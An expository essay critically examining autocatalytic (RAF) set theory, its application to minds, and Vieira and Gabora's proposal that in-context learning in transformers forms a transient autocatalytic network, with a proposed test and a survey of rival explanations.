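With a two-letter alphabet, food strings of up to two letters and $\lambda = 4$, the probability of a RAF set is above 99%. At a maximum string length of $n = 20$, each string would have to catalyse 80 joining reactions, or about one in 470,000. If the average number of reactions each string catalyses grows more slowly than $n$, the probability of a RAF set falls towards zero as $n$ increases.

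The level of catalysis that guarantees a self-sustaining network is higher than the level needed in practice. Hordijk and Steel had already run simulations in 2004, and in *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets*, Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman (2012) put the required level at between one and two catalysed reactions per molecule for strings of up to at least 20 letters.

Constructible sets need far more catalysis. Their first reactions must find catalysts among the six strings of this example's food set, whereas a RAF set can draw on all 2.1 million strings. If all strings are equally active, Mossel and Steel's bound puts the chance of a constructible set at no more than one half when each string catalyses fewer than about 43,700 joining reactions. Raising the maximum string length from 20 to 21 more than doubles that number, but the number in the guarantee for RAF sets rises only from 80 to 84.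 Random chemistry can therefore easily produce networks that would sustain themselves once started, but it rarely produces networks that can start from food with a catalyst already present at every step.

Hordijk and colleagues found much smaller autocatalytic sets than Kauffman had expected. He thought such a set would appear as a "giant component" that includes most of the network, as happens when one links points at random until nearly all are connected. At a level of catalysis where about half of the simulated networks contained a RAF set, the maxRAF included about 15% of the reactions for short strings and 6% for strings of up to 16 letters. Vieira and Gabora cite this study for their working assumption that a largely self-sustaining system has a maxRAF covering at least half of its representations, but the sets found near that level of catalysis were far smaller.

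The thresholds also depend on how catalysis is distributed. Mossel and Steel assumed that a molecule is equally likely to catalyse any joining reaction. Kim and Sönmez (2026), in *Can a self-sustaining chemical network emerge due to just a few catalysts?*, gave each molecule $x$ its own activity $W_x$ and each pair of molecule and reaction a compatibility $K(x,r)$, so that $x$ catalyses $r$ with probability

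$$1-\exp\big(-\lambda\,W_x\,K(x,r)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is now the general level of catalysis. If a few molecules are far more active than the rest, a RAF set can become almost certain even as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, and sometimes one molecule is enough. Kim and Sönmez also constructed cases in which Mossel and Steel's criteria fail because catalysis depends on the reaction. A threshold derived for one pattern of catalysis therefore can't simply be carried over to another network, least of all to a mind, where associations are anything but random.

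### Can such a network evolve?

Kauffman hoped that autocatalytic sets could evolve before genes existed. Some sets would grow faster than others, divide and pass on their composition. Vasas, Szathmáry and Santos argued in *Lack of evolvability in self-sustaining autocatalytic networks constraints metabolism-first scenarios* (2010) that the copies would be too inaccurate for the sets to evolve.

They tested a model of clusters of lipids, the fatty molecules that form membranes. The molecules in a cluster help it attract more, and once it has doubled in size it splits at random. In a small version with ten kinds of molecule and 220 possible starting clusters, they gave one composition a growth advantage. A composition ranked 196th in frequency became about 21% more common when favoured, but stayed near the bottom of the ranking. Favouring the fifth most common composition increased its frequency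 by 3.6% and left the order of the top 24 unchanged. In a population of 1,500 clusters with 100 kinds of molecule, selection had almost no effect, because splitting mixed up the contents so much that a cluster could produce another composition as readily as its own.

This result did not settle whether Kauffman's sets can evolve, because they consist of polymers, not lipids. Kauffman studied the polymer networks directly with Vasas, Szathmáry, Santos and Chrisantha Fernando in *Evolution before genes* (2012). They looked for cores, groups of molecules in which each one helps to produce all the others, like c and d in the example. The original networks contained a single core and always settled into the same state, so there were no alternatives to select between. When molecules could block one another, the networks had several stable states, but they moved between them or got stuck in one regardless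 of which state the researchers favoured.

Selection worked only after Vasas and colleagues allowed rare uncatalysed reactions to create new kinds of molecule. In five of 460 runs, these reactions started a lasting new cycle of production, called a core. A compartment could then contain the new core or lack it, and pass this difference on when it divided. Compartments with the core grew faster and made up most of the population, but giving those without it a 1% advantage reversed the outcome. Each core carries one bit of heritable information, its presence or absence, and the researchers doubted that such networks could evolve without limit.

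RAF theorists mainly reply that large RAF sets contain many smaller ones. Hordijk and colleagues proved that the number of irreducible RAF sets within a single RAF set can grow exponentially with its size, and they suggested that compartments could gain, lose and recombine these subsets. *Impact of composition on the dynamics of autocatalytic sets* (2020) likewise attributes the capacity to evolve to compartments that share resources and exchange molecules, which allows different parts of the maxRAF to survive in different places. Neither argument shows that a single well-mixed network with one core can evolve.

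The dispute matters for world models because a network that always returns to the same state can maintain itself without recording anything about its surroundings. To represent one town rather than another, a network needs many possible stable states, and its experience has to determine which one it enters. A network can be a RAF set without meeting either condition.

### Thoughts in place of molecules

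Liane Gabora, a psychologist, had been applying Kauffman's idea to minds since the late 1990s. Her *Conceptual closure* describes how separate memories could join into a worldview, with memories and abstractions in place of molecules and one memory's evoking another in place of catalysis. Gabora and Steel (2017), in *Autocatalytic networks in cognition and the origin of culture*, then restated this in the terms of RAF theory:

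| Term | Origin of life | Model of the mind |
|---|---|---|
| Food set | Simple molecules in the environment | Innate knowledge and stimuli |
| Inputs and products | Molecules | Memories, concepts and ideas |
| Reactions | Joining and splitting | Learning and reflection |
| Catalysts | Molecules | Stimuli and other mental representations |

In one example, a person thinking about a dog wonders what their mother would make of it. The idea of the dog is the input, the mother's point of view is the catalyst, and a changed opinion of the dog is the product. In another, where the catalyst is an outside stimulus, someone who knows that a piece of wood is sappy sees it burning well and concludes that sappy wood burns well.

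Gabora and Steel use this difference to explain a change in human evolution. They follow the psychologist Merlin Donald, who proposed that early humans such as *Homo habilis* could respond to the present but not call up memories at will. *Homo erectus*, whose brain was about a quarter larger, could rehearse and revise its own thoughts. In the model, larger brains store memories in more detail. Detailed memories have more features in common, so they evoke one another more often. Outside events drive almost every change of thought until these reminders reach a critical rate. Thoughts then prompt further thoughts in lasting chains, and memory fills with the results, which can prompt still more. If the rate gets too high, everything reminds the person of everything else.

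This closely matches the contrast between self-driven and externally prompted activity, and it makes the idea of a threshold in mental organisation more precise. But the analogy changes the meaning of "catalyst", because a chemical catalyst is unchanged by the reaction, whereas Gabora and Steel allow a catalysing thought to change. For example, when someone remembers a rock denting a piece of wood, their ideas of both the rock and the wood may change. The model distinguishes input from catalyst mainly by which one has the person's attention. It also leaves out inhibition, although one thought can suppress another.

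### What is measured and what the modeller assigns

Biochemists looking for RAF sets in a microbe can take the reactions and many of the catalysts from experiments, but Gabora and Steel had no such list for a mind. They write that the reactions and catalysts in their model are "not prescribed in advance", and they did not measure the rate of reminders in any person, let alone in *Homo habilis*. They derive the critical rate from general results about random networks and branching processes, using what they call "overly-simplified models". *Modeling a Cognitive Transition at the Origin of Cultural Evolution* (2020), a later version, describes the model as abstract "by necessity".

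Their central proposition is that a mind contains a RAF set made up of all the updates to its thoughts that have occurred since conception. This is nearly true by definition, because the model counts a change of thought as an update only if something prompted it. The prompt is either a stimulus, which belongs to the food set, or an earlier thought, which previous updates produced. Every update therefore has its inputs and a catalyst when it happens, and the whole history also forms a constructible set, which random chemistry rarely produces.

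A mind that only reacts to outside events therefore also has a RAF set. Gabora and Steel describe the transition to self-prompted thought as the emergence of such a set, but in their proposition the set exists both below and above the threshold, and only the length and number of the chains of thought within it change. Finding a RAF set is thus not evidence that a system drives its own activity. The set also cannot shrink, because it includes every past update, even those involving forgotten thoughts, so a network that forms for one prompt and dissolves with the next would need a different definition.

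Gabora, Beckage and Steel used data on conceptual change in 2022. Vieira and Gabora cite this work as an extension of the framework to cognition. Such data record what people say or do, but not the network that links their ideas.

If a child says in one interview that the Earth is flat and in a later one that it is round, the answers show that a belief has changed, but not which earlier ideas combined to produce the new belief or what prompted the change. The modeller therefore has to supply the reactions and catalysts. The algorithm then reliably finds the maxRAF, but a different choice of catalysts could give a different maxRAF for the same answers.

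A more demanding test would specify the food set, reactions and catalysts before looking for a RAF set, and then remove one of these elements. In the small chemical example, the theory predicts that removing b stops everything, while removing r3 leaves r1 and r2 intact. A cognitive model that predicted what a child would fail to understand without a particular idea could be proved wrong, so it would tell us more if it were right.

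## The proposal that in-context learning is a transient autocatalytic network

A language model suits such a test better than a child does because researchers can record its activations, erase some of them and rerun the same prompt. They could therefore specify the food set, reactions and catalysts before checking the predictions. Vieira and Gabora assign these roles to the parts of a transformer, so their proposal is concrete enough to examine.

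### Attention as a reaction

In attention, a position compares its query with the keys at other positions and blends their values accordingly. Vieira and Gabora treat each such operation as a reaction. The values $v_i$ are the inputs, the query $q$ is the catalyst because it determines which values count, and the blend is the product:

$$v_1, v_2, \dots, v_n \;\xrightarrow{\;q\;}\; \sum_i \alpha_i v_i \qquad\text{with}\qquad \alpha_i = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q^{T}k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

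The keys $k_i$ have no role of their own in this scheme, although the shares $\alpha_i$ depend on them as much as on the query.

The query comes from a vector that earlier layers have changed. Some reactions therefore produce the catalysts of later ones, which Vieira and Gabora call the essence of reflexive autocatalysis. The food set consists of the tokens and their learned vectors. Each layer builds its representations from those of the layer below, and Vieira and Gabora conclude that transformers build a hierarchy of RAF sets.

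Pre-training is supposed to make this network large. The paper's main example is masked language modelling, which was used to train the 2018 model BERT. This method hides some of the tokens in a text and has the model predict them from the words on both sides. Because it hides different tokens each time, any token may be a clue in one round and a target in another. Vieira and Gabora argue that this raises the "catalytic density", the average number of representations that can catalyse each operation, until a large self-sustaining network appears, which they call a global maxRAF.

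Vieira and Gabora describe the trained network as a case of static closure, in which fixed representations enable one another. Dynamic closure would require the system to keep reorganising as it learns. A person who meets a fact that conflicts with their beliefs can fit it in and risk distorting it, rebuild the beliefs and risk instability, or keep the fact separate and risk fragmentation. They think people are good at choosing among these options, and leave open whether language models could do the same.

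Closure in this sense does not require accuracy. The paper contrasts the usual training aim of reducing prediction errors with a closure objective that combines the size of the largest RAF set, the degree of mutual catalysis and the stability of the structure. It uses two cases to argue that these aims can diverge. A lookup table may predict its training data perfectly although its parts hardly support one another, while a tightly connected set of false beliefs may support itself and predict badly. The argument is informal, since the paper does not specify the function that combines the three quantities. It is also inconsistent, because it treats a low value as poor closure in the first case and as strong closure in the second. But the conclusion is plausible, and it means that finding a RAF set in a language model would not by itself show that the model has a world model. Researchers would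 also have to show that the set reflects the process that produced the data.

### What the prompt contributes

On this account, in-context learning is the rapid formation of a small RAF set within the large one, with the prompt supplying both food and catalysts. In the prompt *cat → chat, dog → chien, house →*, the word pairs would be food from which the model builds a representation of the task, and the repeated arrow would be a catalyst that makes some operations more likely. The resulting representations and operations then enable one another until a new prompt dissolves the network.

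Two years earlier, Gabora and Bach had written that "current AIs are not autocatalytic". The two positions are closer than they seem, because the 2024 article allows for a transient stage, before a network's own products can replace the outside stimulus. If in-context learning depends on the user's prompt throughout, it has reached only this stage. Yet Vieira and Gabora also call the network that the prompt produces "self-sustaining", which fits the later stage better.

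The word "transient" also needs care. *Cumulative, Adaptive, Open-ended Change through Self-Other Reorganization* (2024) used "transient RAFs" for networks whose elements or reaction paths are unstable. In a language model, the elements are stable as long as the text remains. RAF theory allows a network to disappear when its food does, so a set can be both self-sustaining and short-lived. But adding food never destroys a RAF set. If a user gives examples of French translation and then examples of plurals in the same conversation, the French examples remain in the context, so the French network should still exist beside the new one. To explain why the model now forms plurals, the theory would need a way for one network to suppress another, and the paper's definitions include no inhibition. The old network would dissolve only if the old text were replaced, and every account of in-context learning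 predicts that loss, because the activations depend on the context.

### Three toy experiments

Vieira and Gabora present three small experiments as illustrations of the principles, not as evidence about consciousness. None of them gives a trained model a new task in a prompt, so none tests the claim about in-context learning.

The first simulates a random network of 20 elements and 50 possible reactions, with three elements as food. Each element has the same probability $p$ of catalysing each reaction. The largest RAF set contains fewer than five reactions when $p$ is below about 0.12 and most of the reactions soon after $p$ passes 0.15, with the transition near 0.13. At 0.13, a reaction has 2.6 catalysts on average, and about a third of the reactions have at least one food element as a catalyst. Much of the network could therefore run without any of its products catalysing anything. The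 procedure also seems to measure a constructible set, which is narrower than the RAF set, because it repeatedly applies reactions "whose catalysts are available". And a steep curve for one small network doesn't establish a phase transition, which would require testing whether the curve becomes steeper in larger and larger networks.

The second experiment has no reactions. It links 100 points at random and measures the share that belong to the largest connected group. This group begins to dominate when the probability of a link reaches about 0.01, or about one link per point, as Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed for random graphs in 1960. Vieira and Gabora use the connected group as a stand-in for the maxRAF, but the two can behave very differently. In *On RAF sets and autocatalytic cycles in random reaction networks*, Filisetti, Villani and colleagues (2015) simulated 1,000 random chemistries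 at each level of catalysis. Loops of molecules that catalyse one another's formation appeared once each molecule catalysed about one reaction on average. RAF sets appeared only at about 2.5, because many of the loops needed ingredients that the network could not make from food. Such loops are therefore a poor guide to RAF sets, and connectedness alone is a worse one.

The third experiment is the only one with a transformer. It has two layers, four heads and vectors of 32 numbers, and it learns to fill in hidden tokens in sequences of ten. The researchers track the entropy of attention,

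$$H = -\sum_i \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i$$

which is 2.3 if a head spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens and zero if it attends to only one. Entropy falls during training, and Vieira and Gabora interpret this as the formation of a RAF set in which specific tokens catalyse one another's representations. They do not list any reactions or compute a RAF set, however. A head that simply learns to copy the previous token would also lower the entropy. The interpretation is also at odds with the rest of the paper. Here other tokens are the catalysts, whereas in the account of attention they supply the inputs. If they are catalysts, more focused attention means fewer of them per operation, but the paper's theory says that large RAF sets need more.

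### When does a query catalyse?

RAF theory treats catalysis as all or nothing, but attention is a matter of degree. Softmax gives some weight to every position that the causal mask allows. A token whose score is 10 below the highest still receives about 1/22,000 of the top token's weight. If any nonzero weight counts, every earlier token is an input to every attention operation. Researchers would have to ignore weights below some cut-off, and the size of the network would depend on the cut-off they chose.

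A fixed cut-off would also make the network sparser as the prompt grew, even if the model continued to process the text in the same way. The shares at one position add up to one, so no more than 100 tokens can each receive 1% or more. That could include every token in a 100-token prompt, but at most about 7% of those in a 1,400-token prompt.

Researchers can reasonably address this problem by removing a feature and measuring how much the result changes, rather than reading catalysis from the attention shares. They can then repeat the analysis with several cut-offs. If the same RAF set appears over a wide range of cut-offs, the choice of cut-off hardly matters. Chemical models simplify in a similar way. Kim and Sönmez let molecules differ in activity, but in any one network a molecule either catalyses a reaction or does not.

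The choice of the query as catalyst is harder to defend. A catalyst enables a reaction without being used up, so it can act again. One head uses a query at one position, and software can then discard it. The values, which the proposal treats as inputs, remain available to every later position. By this standard, the roles are nearly reversed, and the weights are the best candidates for catalysts because they take part in every forward pass unchanged. But the network does not make its weights while it processes a prompt, whereas a cell makes its own enzymes. The RAF definition sets no condition on how often an element can be used, so the query can still formally count as a catalyst. Gabora and Steel had already used the term more loosely by allowing a catalysing thought to change.

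### A definition that nearly every computation meets

Under the paper's assignment, any transformer contains a RAF set. The first layer computes its queries and values from the tokens' vectors using fixed weights, so every operation in that layer has its inputs and its catalyst from the start. Each layer's products then supply the next. The forward pass is therefore a constructible set, in which every catalyst is present before its first use, and every constructible set is a RAF set. This is true even of a network with random weights that can't do anything useful. It would also be true of a spreadsheet in which each formula took its number from one cell and the condition that switched it on from another.

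Vieira and Gabora define constraint closure as the presence of a RAF set in a system of representations, so the spreadsheet would have closure too.

Three results from chemistry explain why the label is so easy to earn. Golnik, Gatter and colleagues (2026), in *Minimality in Reflexive and Stoichiometric Autocatalysis*, prove that any set of reactions that can run from food becomes a RAF set under a suitable choice of catalysts, and that there are infinitely many such choices. If the modeller assigns the catalysts, the label may reflect only the assignment. Golnik, Gatter and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging two theoretical frameworks of autocatalysis*, give a minimal example of a RAF set in which nothing contributes to its own production, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ as food and the catalysts in brackets:

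```
x1 → x3   [x2]
x2 → x4   [x3]
```

The first product enables the second reaction, which ends the chain. This chain is constructible, like a forward pass. The same paper proves that a RAF set that is not constructible must contain a closed circuit, in which each reaction needs something that the next one makes. Filisetti and colleagues point out that a RAF set can be a simple chain if a food element is also a catalyst, but must contain a loop if no food element catalyses anything. Vieira and Gabora let the prompt catalyse reactions, so their definition does not guarantee a loop.

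They could reply that they present autocatalytic structure only as a necessary condition for consciousness, and a necessary condition may be weak. They also say in the paper that transformers lack the self-driven organisation that a conscious system would need. This is a fair defence of the claim about consciousness, but not of the claim about in-context learning, which is supposed to explain why a model can suddenly do a new task. A property that the model has before it reads the prompt, and would have with random weights, cannot explain that. The proposal becomes informative if it requires a RAF set that is not constructible, and therefore requires the circuit. It would then have to be shown that a transformer contains such a set.

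### Where a loop could close

If each activation vector counts as a separate element, a transformer contains no loops. Layer 10 cannot affect layer 9 in the same forward pass, and the causal mask stops later tokens from affecting earlier ones. The mutual dependence that Vieira and Gabora describe comes from masked language modelling, where tokens on both sides of a gap can influence the prediction for it. GPT-style models lack this dependence because they process text in one direction.

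This objection has a good answer, though the paper does not give it. The elements of a chemical network are types of molecule. No single molecule of c helps to produce itself either. One molecule of c helps to make a molecule of d, which later helps to make another molecule of c. The chain of individual molecules also runs one way in time, and it forms a loop only when all molecules of one kind count as the same element.

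The same can be done with words. In the random walk over a hidden grid, the vector at one "apple" affects the vector at the following "bird", which can affect the vector at the next "apple". Treating every occurrence of a word as one element turns this chain into a loop. This loop differs from the chemical one because a molecule of d helps to produce the next molecule of c, whereas "bird" does not help to produce the next "apple" in the user's text, which comes from the program that generated the walk. Earlier vectors affect only how the model represents a word that arrives from outside.

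The generation loop removes this limit. When the model continues the walk itself, its representation of the grid influences which word it writes, and that word becomes part of the evidence for the grid in the next forward pass. A product can then help cause later instances of its own type, which is much closer to autocatalysis in chemistry. Long chains of written reasoning might contain many such loops.

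But most in-context learning does not need this loop. A model that has read *cat → chat, dog → chien, house →* computes the first token of its answer in a single pass, before it has written anything to read back. The same is true in tests of whether a model names a valid neighbour on the grid. If loops exist only in generation, they cannot explain how the model learned the task, although they might help it stay on the task in a long reply.

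### The proof of a sudden transition

The paper's most ambitious mathematical claim concerns the size of the largest RAF set. Let $X_n$ be the elements of a network and $R_n$ its reactions, and suppose each element catalyses each reaction with probability $p_n$, independently of all others. The average number of catalysts per reaction is then

$$\rho_n = p_n\,|X_n|$$

According to Theorem 3 in the paper, large networks almost certainly have a RAF set that contains a fixed share of their reactions if $\rho$ is above a critical value $\rho_c$, and almost certainly have no such set if it is below. The range of $\rho$ over which this change happens shrinks towards zero as the networks grow. The theorem assumes that reactions involve a limited number of elements and that, ignoring catalysis, a fixed share of the reactions could run from food.

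To prove the first part, Vieira and Gabora start from the food and add a reaction whenever its inputs and one of its catalysts are already present. They show that this process dies out at low density. They infer that no large RAF set exists, on the grounds that every RAF set must consist of reactions the process adds.

That last step is wrong, as the small chemical network described earlier shows. Its reactions r1 and r2 form a RAF set, but the process stops at once because neither of the catalysts c and d is present at the start. Golnik and colleagues' paper on the two frameworks gives another example, where the process completes one of three reactions and misses the loop formed by the other two. *Self-generating autocatalytic networks* makes clear that a catalyst in a RAF set may come from a later reaction, but the proof applies the stricter rule for constructible sets to all RAF sets.

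The error could make a threshold derived from the process in the proof far too high, because constructible sets need much more catalysis than RAF sets in general. The learning algorithm in the same paper has a similar flaw, since it adds a reaction only if a catalyst is already available. On the small network, it would never add either of the two reactions that sustain each other.

The second part of the theorem has a different problem. Suppose that only one reaction can run directly from food and that all the others depend on its product. The probability that none of the $|X_n|$ elements catalyses it is

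$$\left(1-\frac{\rho}{|X_n|}\right)^{|X_n|} \approx e^{-\rho}$$

At $\rho = 3$ this is about 5%, however large the network. No RAF set can exist in those cases, so at a fixed density the probability of a large one does not approach 1, and it rises smoothly with $\rho$ instead of jumping. Mossel and Steel proved a general version for strings. With a fixed food set and an average of $\lambda$ catalysts per joining reaction, the probability of a RAF set is at most about $1-\exp(-2\lambda x_t^2)$, where $x_t$ is the number of food strings. This bound is very close to 1 if there are many food strings, but the theorem as stated allows few. Its proof also falls short of the stated result, because it shows only that the network expands with a probability "bounded away from 0".

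A weaker version of the claim is still supported. *Autocatalytic sets in a partitioned biochemical network* (2013) proves, for a broad class of networks, that the probability of a RAF set approaches one exponentially fast as the average number of catalysts per reaction increases. Vieira and Gabora call this average catalytic density, so they chose the right quantity. *Autocatalytic Networks at the Basis of Life’s Origin and Organization* also describes the transition in Kauffman's original polymer model as sharp, although in that model the number of catalysts per reaction increases rapidly as the network grows.

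Even a corrected theorem would describe random networks, whereas training shapes the links in a language model. Gabora and Steel themselves warned in 2017 that results about RAF sets in chemistry do not apply directly to the evolution of human thought.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Vieira and Gabora intend the theorem to explain the emergent abilities of large language models. They rely on *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which describes tasks, such as multi-step arithmetic, on which smaller models performed at about chance level and larger ones did much better. They argue that an ability that needs many operations that support one another will be missing until the network crosses its threshold, and will then appear over a narrow range of model sizes.

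Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the apparent jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 0.1%. At 80% per digit it scores 11%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. The skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. With measures that give partial credit, the improvement on arithmetic looked smooth.

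This makes a jump in a benchmark score poor evidence of a threshold inside the model. It doesn't rule one out, since a sudden internal change could have gradual effects on the output. Vieira and Gabora concede in their appendix that the underlying quantity need not be discontinuous. Smooth and sudden improvement therefore both fit their account, and neither is much evidence for it.

Controlled training provides more direct evidence for thresholds. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained transformers on an artificial language whose grammar they designed. Once a network had learned the general rules of the language, its performance on some narrow tasks suddenly began to improve. The researchers compared this to percolation on a graph with two kinds of points, and their model predicted how the timing of the improvement would change when they altered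 the structure of the data.

These experiments support the idea that learning can speed up once enough separate facts connect, but not the idea that the connected parts sustain one another. Percolation requires only links, so a graph can percolate without food, catalysts or a closed loop. *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (Marín, 2025) also draws on Kauffman to explain sudden abilities, but it uses his theory of the "adjacent possible", which concerns the options within reach of a system's present state. Confirming that theory would not be evidence for RAF sets either.

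Vieira and Gabora make one prediction that goes beyond percolation. They suggest measuring the maxRAF during training and expect an ability to appear when it contains more than a threshold share of all representations, by default half. Testing this would first require computing a RAF set in a real model.

### A test on a working model

Vieira and Gabora published their paper on 18 May 2026, and by early October no reply or experimental follow-up seems to have appeared. They leave adapting RAF algorithms to large networks of representations to future work. A first test could be much smaller, and the random walk on a grid of 16 words is a good candidate. Its true structure is known, and earlier experiments have identified attention heads that copy the previous word and others that retrieve what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word.

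A circuit analysis would supply the reactions, using interventions to trace which features each head reads and what it writes. A feature would count as an input if it changes what a head copies, and as a catalyst if it changes only where the head attends. The text and the weights would be food, and all occurrences of a feature would count as one element. Researchers would have to settle these rules and a range of cut-offs before looking for a RAF set.

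They would then compute the maxRAF twice at each of four lengths (50, 200, 400 and 1,400 tokens), once with the prompt and weights allowed as catalysts and once with only the network's own products allowed. The first computation will almost always find a RAF, for the reasons given above. The second can find one only if the catalysis forms a loop. In the simplest case, where every reaction takes its inputs directly from the text, *Tractable models of self-sustaining autocatalytic networks* (2018) reduces the search to finding a directed cycle in the graph of catalysis. Repeating the computation on a shuffled list of words, and on a network with random weights, would show how much of the result comes from the architecture alone.

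For the next step, deletion, the researchers would use a method from Hordijk and colleagues that removes a reaction from a RAF set and computes whether a smaller RAF set survives. This gives one list of elements whose loss should collapse the whole network and another of elements the network can lose. The researchers would erase members of both lists from the model's activations, along with random directions of equal size as a control. The test does not require the smallest possible RAF set, which they could not expect to find in a large circuit because *Minimal autocatalytic networks* (2012) proves that problem to be NP-hard.

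Finally, they would change the prompt. They could add a second task after the walk, replace the walk, or let the model continue it for a thousand words and then remove the original, leaving only what the model wrote.

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No RAF set when only products may catalyse | The prompt and weights do all the enabling, and in-context learning is a chain of computations |
| Similar RAF sets with random weights or shuffled words | The label describes the architecture and says nothing about learning |
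| A RAF set that appears abruptly just before accuracy climbs | Good support for the proposal, including its claim about thresholds |
| A RAF set that grows gradually with the context | Support for a prompt-built network, but not for a phase transition |
| Predicted fatal deletions do no more harm than others of equal size | The computed network is not the one the model relies on |
| The old network survives when a second task is added | What RAF theory without inhibition predicts, contrary to the idea that a change of task dissolves it |
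| The network disappears when the walk is replaced | Consistent with the proposal and with all its rivals |

The last change to the prompt would be the most informative. If the map of the grid collapsed once the original walk was gone, the user's text had been sustaining it. If the map survived, the model's own output could sustain it, which is more than Vieira and Gabora claim for present systems. Copying could produce the same result, though, because a correct continuation contains the same pairs of neighbours as the original. The researchers could test between these explanations by inserting a few false steps into the model's own text. A copying mechanism would tend to repeat them in proportion to how often they occur. In a network whose parts constrain one another, a false link between "apple" and "phone" should be less likely than one between words that are already close, even when both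 have appeared equally often.

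## Other explanations of in-context learning

Vieira and Gabora's proposal competes with several older explanations of in-context learning, most of which researchers have tested on trained models. Some explain what a model infers from a prompt and others explain how it computes that inference, so more than one can be true of the same model.

### Shifting belief among known hypotheses

A biography usually moves from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. A model that predicts such texts well has to work out early on that it is reading a biography. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, call a hidden property of this kind a concept. Their example of a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". No biography reads like this, but the examples share the step from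 name to nationality, and GPT-3 continued with "Polish". In general, the model's prediction is a weighted mix:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} p(\text{output}\mid c,\text{prompt})\;p(c\mid\text{prompt})$$

Each concept $c$ gives its own prediction, and the prompt determines how much each prediction counts. The prompt only indicates which of the model's already learned concepts applies, so the model learns nothing new about the world from it.

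Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions become as good as possible with enough examples, even though a list of unrelated sentences would be rare in training text. This requires each example to reveal more about the concept than the odd jumps between examples obscure. They also trained transformers and LSTMs on a small artificial dataset with hidden concepts, and both learned in context. LSTMs have no attention, so queries acting as catalysts can't explain their in-context learning.

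Belief updating can also cause abrupt changes in behaviour. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews with swapped labels, "positive" for hostile ones and "negative" for friendly ones. The model weighs two hypotheses, that the labels have their usual meaning or that someone has swapped them. It starts with odds of 1 to 1,024 on a swap, and each example is twice as likely under a swap as under the usual meaning. By Bayes' rule, every example doubles the odds, so after $N$ examples

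$$p(\text{swapped}) = \frac{1}{1+2^{\,10-N}}$$

| Examples | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a swap | 0.1% | 3% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 97% | 99.9% |

Each example adds the same amount of evidence, yet four examples take the probability from 20% to 80%. If the software always picks the likelier label, its output flips completely at the eleventh example. Stronger evidence makes the curve steeper. With starting odds of about one in a billion and examples that are each eight times as likely under a swap, the probability rises from 11% to 89% in two examples.

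No parts connect or sustain one another in this calculation, so a sudden improvement with a longer prompt is not evidence of self-organisation. The log odds rise in a straight line as the prompt gets longer. Plotting log odds instead of accuracy would be a better test, because a network that forms at a critical point should bend that line.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted such a model to Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that matched a personality trait, such as narcissism, which the model was initially unlikely to imitate. In some runs they also added a steering vector, a direction in the activations associated with the trait. Their formula for the log odds is

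$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m$$

where $b$ is the model's initial belief, $N$ the number of examples and $m$ the strength of the steering. The other letters are fitted constants. When $\alpha$ is above zero, each further example counts for less. Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the behaviour should switch. With invented values of $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, that is 36 examples, and steering that adds 2 to the log odds brings it down to 16.

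The formula predicted Llama's behaviour at steering strengths that were not used to fit it, with an average correlation of 0.98 across five sets of questions. Its predicted switching points correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones. This is the best evidence for belief updating, because the formula also covers interventions on the activations. Vieira and Gabora's theory offers no way to calculate how far a steering vector should move the switch.

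The formula describes averages over many prompts better than single responses, and it covers only a choice between two concepts. Steering also had no clear effect in some other models. The larger weakness is that Xie and colleagues' proof assumes the training data included the concept behind the prompt, so belief updating in this form explains how a model finds the right world model but not how it could build a new one.

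Beliefs can also fall again as a text goes on. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama to rate short stories after each sentence for six emotions, including happiness, sadness and anger. In one story, the happiness rating drops when the hero falls into a hole and recovers after he rescues some frightened creatures. Linear probes predicted these ratings from the activations at the story text alone, before the model received any question, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

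Related beliefs also moved together. Steering the model towards sadness raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The distances between the emotions in the model's ratings correlated closely with those in its activations (0.92) and those derived from human judgements of emotion words (0.93). This is some integration, but the knowledge about emotions was already in the weights. The researchers chose the emotions by hand, and each rating applied to the whole story rather than to a character in it.

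### Filling the slots of a template

The random walks over hidden grids are hard to explain as a choice among known hypotheses. Sixteen words can be arranged in sixteen places in about 21 trillion ways, so the model can't have a separate hypothesis stored for each arrangement. But it could store the grid's layout once and work out from the prompt which word belongs where.

Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues (2023), in *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence*, built a model that works this way. The model is a graph of hidden states, not a transformer, and has a table that lists which observation each state produces. Several states can produce the same word, so "bank" has one state in "bank robber" and another in "river bank". The graph acts as a template, so if the model has learned one room and enters another with the same layout but different colours,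 it can keep the graph and relearn only the table.

The researchers call this rebinding. The model first predicts each token in the prompt from all the others. States that predict correctly stay unchanged as anchors. Where the template confidently predicts one token and the prompt contains another, the model changes the table so that the state produces the new token. For example, a template for reversing the list [A B C D E] can keep the brackets as anchors and replace the letters with K, M, N, P and R.

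On Xie and colleagues' dataset, the graph's states formed five clusters, one for each hidden concept. With prompts made of examples 8 or 10 tokens long, the model predicted the right token at least 95% of the time, compared with less than 75% for a smaller version. But the larger model failed on concepts absent from its training, as Xie and colleagues' transformer and LSTM had. Swaminathan and colleagues conclude that selecting a concept is not enough to explain in-context learning with new content, and that rebinding explains the rest.

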